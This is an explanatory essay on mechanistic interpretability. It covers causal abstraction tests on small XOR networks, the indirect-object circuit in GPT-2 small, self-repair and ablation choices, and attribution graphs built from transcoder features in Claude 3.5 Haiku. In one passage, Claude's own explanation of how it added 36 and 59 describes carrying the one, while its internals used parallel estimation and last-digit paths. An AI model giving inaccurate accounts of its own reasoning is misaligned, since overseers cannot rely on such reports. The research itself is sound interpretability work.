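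Suppose the algorithm computes *u* = "*a* without *b*" and *v* = "*b* without *a*", then outputs "*u* or *v*", and the proposed location of *u* is h₁. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source. The algorithm gets *u* = 1 from the source and *v* = 1 from the base, so it outputs 1. The network gets h₁ = 1 from the source and h₂ = 1 from the base, so it outputs 2, which counts as 1 with a cutoff of 0.5. The other 15 pairs also match, so the accuracy is 1. An algorithm that ends with XOR instead of OR would output 0 for this pair, giving an accuracy of 15/16. The interchange distinguishes the two explanations because it creates a combination of activations that no ordinary input produces.

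This test is based on the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on the algorithm's variables has the same effects as making the corresponding interventions on the network.

### Thousands of explanations for six hidden units

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. It contained 85 perfect circuits, which had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. For the second strategy, they tried only two algorithms. Both could be mapped to locations in the network with perfect interchange accuracy. There were 159 such mappings in total, excluding any that were just narrower versions of others.

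They call two explanations incompatible if they have the same purpose and form but differ in the algorithm or its location. Most of the explanations they found are incompatible by this standard, but one of their examples suggests that fairly small differences can be enough. In another network of the same size, they found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, and they list all 24 interpretations of one circuit.

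In half of the 24, the first neuron computes "not both", and in the other half it computes "neither". The cutoffs imply that its activation is highest when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. An explanation that allowed three values instead of two would therefore cover both readings. The first two interpretations on the list differ only in the final gate. In one, the output is the opposite of a neuron *P*, and in the other, it is 1 only when *P* is 0 and a second neuron *Q* is 1. These disagree only if *P* and *Q* are both 0, which never happens.

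For the same network, Méloux and colleagues also tested 56 formulas for XOR and found perfect mappings for four. Two of these, "(*a* or *b*) and not both" and "not (both or neither)", have opposite values in the same neurons, so they seem to be one algorithm in two notations. Other differences are less trivial. For example, "*a* or *b*" in the first formula can be located in either of two neurons.

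As the networks widened from two units per layer to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit count is a lower bound because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. Both medians exclude networks for which no explanation was found. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

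Training on several tasks had the opposite effect. In networks with three units per layer, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of logic gates the network had to compute at once rose from one to four, with no further significant change at five or six. Méloux and colleagues had expected a drop, because a network with more tasks can use fewer units for each.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It has two hidden layers of 128 units, followed by three layers of three units and a single output. The part from the first three-unit layer onwards contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier part contains any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many, since each of the 3,209 can continue it. But the part in which they counted circuits is about as small as the XOR networks, so the result is better evidence that the problem persists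 with real images than that it persists in large layers.

### Matching almost any algorithm to a network

Méloux and colleagues looked for variables in particular neurons, but a feature may also be a direction that involves several neurons. Researchers therefore often use an alignment map, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates. They look for the algorithm's variables in these coordinates, change them there, and convert back to activations. For example, a simple map replaces h₁ and h₂ with *d* = h₁ − h₂ and *s* = h₁ + h₂. This map is linear, as alignment maps usually are in practice, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps.

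Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without this restriction. They proved that, for any algorithm that solves a task and any network that meets five assumptions, there is an alignment map with perfect interchange accuracy:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
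- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough room for each of the algorithm's variables to have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task for every input.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. Since every input produces distinct activations, the map itself can identify the input from them and compute the algorithm's variable. It puts that variable in one coordinate and everything else it needs in a spare coordinate. When a researcher changes the variable, the inverse map supplies activations that make the rest of the network produce the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

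The thermometer network fails the second assumption, because the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both set h₁ and h₂ to zero. No alignment map, however complicated, can find the variable "*a* or *b*" in that layer, since it is 0 for one of these inputs and 1 for the other. So some algorithms can be ruled out when a network discards information. Transformers may discard less, since Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost surely holds for them before training, if one ignores the rounding of numbers. They acknowledge that the second and third assumptions fail in some settings.

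They also tried to learn such maps in practice. In their first task, a network decides whether two pairs of vectors have the same relation, meaning that the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. For an algorithm that computes the two comparisons separately, interchange accuracy with linear maps fell sharply in the third layer of a small network. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer, and a flexible enough map reached over 80% on a network with random weights. For another algorithm, which copies the first vector before comparing anything, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps with too little capacity, and a map can be hard to find even when it exists.

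The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks the right one. Non-linear maps aligned it perfectly with randomly weighted models of every size, even though these models cannot do the task. The trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters cannot do it either, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them, less accurately. Linear maps were a better indicator of whether a model can do the task. In the largest model, their accuracy roughly followed the model's success at the task during training.

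### No single mechanism, or weak tests?

If many explanations pass, the network may have no single mechanism, or the tests may be too weak to identify it. The random language models are strong evidence that the tests can be weak. An explanation of how a random model picks out Juana passed perfectly, even though the model cannot pick her out. The number of explanations that pass is therefore a poor guide to the number of mechanisms.

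XOR also has only four possible inputs, so an explanation that is wrong about the inside of the network has few chances to make a wrong prediction in the tests. Some of the 24 interpretations pass the tests only because the combinations of activations on which they differ never occur.

But better tests would not always leave a single explanation. If the thermometer network had a spare copy of h₁, and outputs above 0.5 counted as 1, three circuits would compute XOR perfectly, two using one copy each and one using both. A test that identified one copy as the real mechanism would give the wrong answer, because either copy is enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from underspecification, in which there is too little evidence to choose between explanations. The paper recommends more targeted interventions for overdetermination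 and a narrower class of allowed explanations for underspecification. If several explanations still fit equally well, researchers should report all of them.

Explanations at different levels of detail are also compatible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, and that changing the level of abstraction gives other valid interpretations. Méloux and colleagues try to exclude such cases by fixing the form an explanation can take, but they still count formulas separately when they differ only in notation.

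These results don't rule out separable parts. In the example with a spare unit, each unit has a clear job and can be removed on its own, even though the circuit isn't unique. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations for untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate, so even a network that works by chance can have a mechanism.

### What could narrow the choice

One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique as long as they help predict and control a network. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. The reply is weaker when two explanations agree on all the inputs tested but disagree on others, since someone who relies on the wrong one will make mistakes.

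*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) develops the pragmatic reply further. It treats the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a stronger version of an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that physical systems trivially implement computations if implementation is defined loosely enough. The paper keeps the loose definition but denies that every algorithm a network implements explains its behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what happens with new kinds of input. If a child really uses two comparisons to tell whether two shapes and two faces stand in the same relation, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces.

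A result from Sutter and colleagues supports this standard. An alignment map trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with other names. In their ordinary experiments, however, the maps did generalise to test examples outside the training set, so new examples of the same kind are evidently not enough to expose a bad explanation.

Another option is to make the causal criteria stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's states and justify leaving out any component. A later method for splitting up a network's weights goes further by requiring that the unused parts be removable in any combination. Restricting alignment maps to linear ones also helps, but *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can still imitate a variable by linking causally unrelated features. Preferring the simplest explanation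 is not enough either. Many incompatible circuits remained in the XOR networks after Méloux and colleagues selected for simplicity, and *Dead Salmons* describes a model with two minimal explanations that are mirror images, so neither is simpler.

Researchers can also require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Méloux and colleagues favour this approach, which they take from a framework based on cognitive neuroscience. *Dead Salmons* adds a control, in which researchers run the same method on copies of the network with random weights. The probability that the trained network outscores all of 20 such copies by chance is at most 1 in 21. This control would have exposed the perfect scores on random Pythia models. It would not help researchers choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network much better than the random ones.

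Real models learn many tasks, and the experiments with several logic gates suggest that this could reduce the number of explanations. But real models are also much wider, and width increased the number enormously in the small networks. Nobody can tell from networks this small which effect is larger in a language model. Researchers have since found multiple circuits for one behaviour in pretrained language models too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that the circuits were functionally interchangeable, while *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that they were not. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of neurons and found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

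## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit in a pretrained language model is in GPT-2 small, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and it learned from ordinary web text instead of a task researchers designed. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the heads that pick out her name.

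They generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates. GPT-2 gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and they subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times (e^3.56) as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

### Tracing the answer back through the heads

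The basic technique, activation patching, makes the same swap as the interchange intervention in the XOR networks, but here it helps find parts before anyone has an algorithm to test. The model runs on the original sentence, but with one head's output replaced by its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". If the logit difference falls, the head carried information the model needs to choose between Mary and John. The swap preserves information that both sentences share, such as their grammar.

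Later heads may depend on the patched head, so this measures its direct influence and its influence through other heads together. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which holds the other heads at their original values so that the change reaches only a chosen destination. They began with the heads that directly affect the final scores, then looked for the heads that affect those, and worked back towards the input. They ended up with 26 of the 144 heads, in seven groups:

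| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repeat, using the previous-token heads' output |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John" |
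| Name-mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover heads | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The "S" stands for the subject, John. Together the heads detect the repeated name, suppress it, and copy the other one.

Wang and colleagues tested each proposed role separately. At the end of the sentence, the name movers give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. To check that these heads copy names in general, they calculated what each one would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

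The circuit leaves out the multilayer perceptrons. Removing any single perceptron layer after the first makes little difference, but removing all the layers after the first at once makes the wrong name's logit 1.1 higher than the correct name's. The 26 heads therefore account for how information moves between tokens, but not for everything the model needs to do the task.

### Backup heads and a redundant pair

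When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now supplied most of the answer. Four of these eight backup heads behave much like name movers. The other four are more varied, and two of them attend equally to both names and copy both.

A simplified example shows how this misleads someone who removes one head at a time. Suppose that only heads A and B contribute to the logit difference, and that B comes later and writes much more when A's contribution is missing:

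| Removed | A writes | B writes | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| A | 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| B | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing head A alone reduces the total of 3.2 by 0.3, or 9%, and removing head B alone reduces it by 0.2, or 6%, so each head looks unimportant when tested separately. Removing both reduces the total to zero, a much larger drop than the 0.5 obtained by adding their separate effects.

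Wang and colleagues used three criteria to judge a circuit *C* in a model *M*, where *F* is the average logit difference with everything outside the named set removed. Faithfulness requires *F*(*C*) to be close to *F*(*M*). In the example, A alone is a faithful circuit, because it keeps 3.0 of the 3.2. Completeness requires the two to stay close when the same heads are missing from both, so that for every set *K* of heads in the circuit,

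|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| is small.

The circuit that contains only A fails this test, because without A the circuit scores 0 while the model still scores 2.9. Minimality requires that removing any head in the circuit change the score once some set of the other heads has been removed. In the circuit with both heads, B passes easily, because removing it after A lowers the score by 2.9.

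The 26-head circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. A full check of completeness would require testing about 67 million sets of heads, so Wang and colleagues sampled. Random sets and whole groups produced only small gaps between circuit and model. But a greedy search, which added one head at a time to maximize the gap, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit isn't complete. What it lacks is hard to describe, because the sets the search found mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

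Every head passed the minimality test, though removing the weakest changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. The test counts changes in either direction, so when removing the third name mover after the other two raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, the increase counted as evidence that the head belonged.

Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit with 13 heads and no backup or negative heads. It missed the model's logit difference by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. The smaller circuit is more faithful by this measure, but it fails the completeness test on random sets and whole groups of heads, while the larger circuit passes. Both do badly on the sets of heads found by greedy search.

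Even with backup heads, the circuit's heads can be separate parts in Woodward's sense, which requires that parts be independently changeable. Removing the name movers changes only the input to the backup heads, not their weights, so the rule that turns their input into output stays the same. But because of the backup heads, the effect of removing a head doesn't measure what it contributes in the intact model.

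### Heads that work against the answer

The two negative name movers have the same attention pattern as the name movers but lower the score of the name they attend to. The circuit's logit difference was 4.07 with both removed, higher than the whole model's 3.56. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads reduce the average loss by making the model slightly less confident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

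Negative heads also produce some of the apparent backup behaviour. After the name movers were removed, the negative heads suppressed "Mary" less strongly, and one even began to promote it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, credit McDougall and colleagues with tracing part of the backup behaviour to this kind of suppression. A head that suppresses a name promoted by earlier heads has less to suppress when those heads are removed. The score then falls less than expected, even though no spare copying head has taken over.

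### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused the backup behaviour, since dropout should favour networks that can work without some of their units. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for backup behaviour, although it may still contribute in GPT-2.

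They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the answer's score, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how the score changes when they remove the layer's output and let later layers respond. In the two-head example, A's direct effect is 3.0 and its total effect is 0.3. In the real model, when they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late perceptrons that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

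Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on general text, where they measured

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

For head A, this is −0.3 − (−3.0) = 2.7. Self-repair also appeared in many later heads across several families of models, but it was much messier than in the example. Even for one head, the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes removing a head improved the prediction.

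Some of this repair involves no other head or perceptron. Before it calculates the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number *S* that is proportional to the stream's length, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor *S*′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer, with nothing after it to respond,

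change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect.

If the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The rescaling therefore offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 drop. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair, so a small ablation effect isn't enough to show that a model has a backup component.

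Layers can also counteract one another in an intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It averaged about −0.2 in five of seven model families, so each layer partly cancelled the one before. The pattern developed during training. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion.

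Ablating a layer also has less effect when the next layer removes part of its output. If a layer adds 1.0 in some direction and the next layer removes 0.3 of that, ablating the first layer lowers the total by only 0.7. Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it doesn't explain the negative heads there. But in many newer models, it is a reason not to treat a layer's output as a lasting contribution.

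### Scores that depend on the ablation

The 87% figure also depends on how Wang and colleagues removed the rest of the model. They replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, using a separate average for each template. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven studies that used ablation or patching and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested the indirect-object circuit with different procedures.

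The circuit specifies connections between particular heads at particular tokens, but the original test removed whole heads. When Miller and colleagues removed connections instead, which better matches that specification, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the reduced model favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when they used activations from individual altered sentences instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every token instead of only the specified ones.

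The percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers even depends on whether one averages across sentences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit recovers 100%. Taking a percentage for each sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues calculated the percentages first and got substantially higher scores. The scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

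Some of these choices change what the circuit has to do. The averages from three-name sentences still contain the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Setting the outside heads to zero removes that information, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model produce a name at all.

Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny transformer whose weights came from a human-written program, so its true algorithm was known. The transformer calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero removes this information, but swapping in its value from another input changes nothing. Whether the connection counts as part of the circuit therefore depends on which ablation is used, even when the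 network's algorithm is fully known.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* gives a recent example from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries also had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model's preference depended on these activations being present, but there was no sign that they contained the answer.

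### Many circuits in one model

If reasonable procedures give different scores, automated searches that maximise those scores may also find different circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* tested this on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by varying seven choices, including the search method, ablation, performance measure and prompt wording, with all options taken from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed procedure then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

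Two of these statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections. No single choice explained all the disagreement. Using the same performance measure throughout reduced it most, but 59.4% of pairs still disagreed.

Much of the disagreement, however, came from differences in circuit size. Comparing only the locations of equal-sized circuits lowered the figure to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. An "early" and a "late" circuit may also be different pieces of one route. The route that Wang and colleagues traced runs from duplicate-token heads in the first few layers to name movers near the top. A third of the circuits in the study had just ten connections, too few to contain that route.

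The circuits did not behave alike either. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of sentences, barely more than chance would produce given their accuracies. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, and 51% is close to guessing between two names. But agreement beyond chance was low at every size, so weak circuits don't fully explain the differences. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which found interchangeable circuits, varied the statistics of the inputs instead of the method of analysis. These results leave open how many of the alternative circuits are different mechanisms and how many are different samples from the same mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* covers only one model and one task.

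Exhaustive enumeration, which Méloux and colleagues could do for whole XOR networks, is possible in a language model if one first narrows the search to a few neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* did this in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the answer is Scar and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, the study selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

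This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did. The study then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the answer, depending on the model and the question. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led the intermediate one by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 cases with a larger lead. The cutoff was chosen after some of the results had been seen, so the pattern needs confirmation. The pattern may also arise partly because fewer neurons can overturn a small lead, which leaves more of the group free to form another sufficient subset. Neurons that can change an answer are not necessarily the ones that normally produce it. Activations from an unrelated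 two-step question also reduced the lead considerably, so part of the effect was disruption.

The same study cites Chen and colleagues (2026), who found structurally different circuits for one task in larger language models. In one of those circuits, no single connection was essential.

### Roles without a sharp boundary

The strongest evidence for separate roles in GPT-2 small comes from changing the heads' outputs. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send two signals about the repeated name, its identity and the position where it first appeared. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were reversed. Reversing the position signal changed the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from 3.55 to −0.99, and reversing the name signal reduced it to 1.77. Reversing both changed it to −3.16, so the model favored "John" almost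 as strongly as it had favored "Mary". Four of the model's 144 heads therefore have an identifiable joint role, which can be used to predict the direction in which the answer will shift.

Knowing the roles also helps predict mistakes. If the model finds the right name by eliminating the repeated one, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives her the milk, and the share of sentences on which the model favored the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the share was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

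These results do not depend on whether the circuit has 13 heads or 26. It is easier to establish the roles than to establish which heads belong to the circuit, especially because several heads share each role and a single attention computation may be spread over more than one head. Wang and colleagues identified eight backup heads by keeping those whose effect exceeded 2% after the name movers were removed. They describe the choice as arbitrary and report that a different selection would not have changed the circuit's behaviour much.

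## Sparse features and attribution graphs in large language models

Attention heads and neurons rarely serve a single function, so many researchers who study models larger than GPT-2 small no longer treat them as the basic parts of a model. Instead, they train a second network to find new units in the model's activations. Anthropic has applied this approach to its commercial Claude models.

### Learning a dictionary of features

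The simplest second network of this kind is a sparse autoencoder. It takes a vector of activations *x* and rebuilds it as a weighted sum of directions from a learned list, the dictionary:

- *a*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)
- *x̂* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, with length one, and *a*ᵢ is how active the feature is. Training adjusts *e*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ and *d*ᵢ to minimise, over many activations,

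‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *a*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each active feature. Because of superposition, the dictionary usually has many more entries than the vector has numbers, so without the penalty, countless combinations of entries could rebuild the same vector.

Lowering one term tends to raise the other. If a single feature is present with strength 1 and λ is 0.1, the loss is (1 − *a*)² + 0.1*a*, which is lowest at *a* = 0.95. The penalty therefore reduces activity but introduces a small reconstruction error. Once the autoencoder has learned a dictionary, a researcher reads the texts on which each feature is active and labels the feature, for example "Texas".

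Barez and colleagues trace the method to decades of work on sparse coding and note that by mid-2024 researchers were using it on models with billions of parameters.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how the network got from one set of activations to the next. Perceptron layers make this hard to trace because a feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They instead trained transcoders, which have the same design as sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a perceptron layer's output from its input. A transcoder imitates the layer with a wider one in which few units are active at a time, whereas weight decomposition, a later alternative, divides the original weights. In language models with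 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

Anthropic's researchers extended the idea across layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted perceptron output at that layer and every later one. For layer *l*,

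- *a*ₗ = JumpReLU(*E*ₗ*x*ₗ)
- *ŷ*ₗ = *D*₁,ₗ*a*₁ + *D*₂,ₗ*a*₂ + … + *D*ₗ,ₗ*a*ₗ

where *x*ₗ is the residual stream, *a*ₗ lists the activities of the layer's features, and the matrices *E* and *D* contain the learned input and output directions. JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The training loss again has two terms:

Σₗ ‖*ŷ*ₗ − *y*ₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(*c*‖*d*ᵢ‖*a*ᵢ)

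The first sum compares the predictions with the real perceptron outputs *y*ₗ. In the second, ‖*d*ᵢ‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all of feature *i*'s output directions. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty depends mainly on whether a feature is active. If the same information matters in ten layers, one feature can supply it to all ten, which makes the resulting circuits much simpler.

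### Building a graph for one prompt

Replacing each perceptron's output with the transcoder's prediction gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one with 10 million features on an 18-layer language model. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. They used only prompts whose next token the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so that easy continuations would not inflate the figure.

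A replacement model that agrees with the original only half the time isn't enough to explain a particular answer, so researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and layer-normalisation denominators, and hold these fixed. At each layer, they also add an error term equal to the difference between the perceptron's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The local model's output then matches the original's exactly. This match isn't evidence that the features are right, because the error terms supply whatever the features miss and would produce the same match with any dictionary, even a random one.

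With attention and normalisation fixed, features affect one another by simple addition, and researchers can draw the computation as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s*→*t*)

where *w* adds up all the direct routes from one to the other through the residual stream and the attention heads. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges.

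Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has activity 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". The edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. A feature for naming capitals contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and an error term contributes 0.3, which brings the total to 3.5. If the threshold is 2, the "Austin" feature is active at 3.5. Without the "Texas" feature, the total would be 1.5 and the "Austin" feature would be off.

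About a hundred features are active at each token, and a full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to the nodes and edges that contribute most to the output. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by a fifth. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, so researchers manually group features with similar meanings and roles into "supernodes".

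### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, with a dictionary of 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have identified the state first or memorised an association between the two cities.

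In the graph, "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features, and the word "capital" feeds a group of features that promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" features and the capital-name features both feed features that promote "Austin". There are also direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the graph contains a shortcut as well as the two-step route through "Texas".

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude itself. They first grouped and labeled the features, then pushed each group to a negative multiple of its normal activity. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "Austin" but had little effect on the features for naming capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened the features for naming capitals but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting the features for naming capitals made the model continue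 with something other than a capital.

They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The swap should not have produced California's capital if the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Features for places other than US states sometimes had to be added more strongly to change the answer, so the step from place to capital may be adapted to states in particular.

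These groups nearly pass Woodward's test, since the researchers could change the state without changing the request for a capital, and vice versa. But giving a group negative activity is a stronger intervention than removing it, and may put the model in a condition that no ordinary text produces. The swap is better evidence because it led to a specific correct answer, which disruption alone would be unlikely to do.

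Claude's mechanism for addition separates into parts even more clearly. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute the sum's last digit, 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, its response instead described the standard method of carrying the one.

The features that combine 6 and 9 are also active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, they help to predict the publication year by adding the 6 in the volume number to the last digit of the year before the journal's first volume, which was 9. Replacing them with features that combine 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The features evidently perform the same addition in both settings, though Lindsey and colleagues do not establish how the model detects that a citation requires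 it.

Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes for almost every prompt, but only some of these routes were modular in the sense that they handled separate aspects of the task. They also often found features late in the network that lower the score of the likely answer, including one that lowers the score of "Austin". These features resemble the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, and Lindsey and colleagues likewise suspect that the features regulate the model's confidence.

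### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in those cases the graphs cover only a small part of what the model does. They found features for a planned rhyme before the line began in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the dictionary lacks features for some of the planned words.

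An error term has no incoming edges, so a path cannot be traced back past one. The graph also treats attention as fixed, so it includes the information a head moved from one token to another but not why the head attended to the first token. When Claude gives the opposite of "small", features for opposites seem to act by changing where heads attend, so the graph is missing a central step in the computation.

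The interventions are also less independent of the graph than they appear, because the researchers hold the activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer. This guarantees that effects on earlier features agree with the graph's direct edges. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's output.

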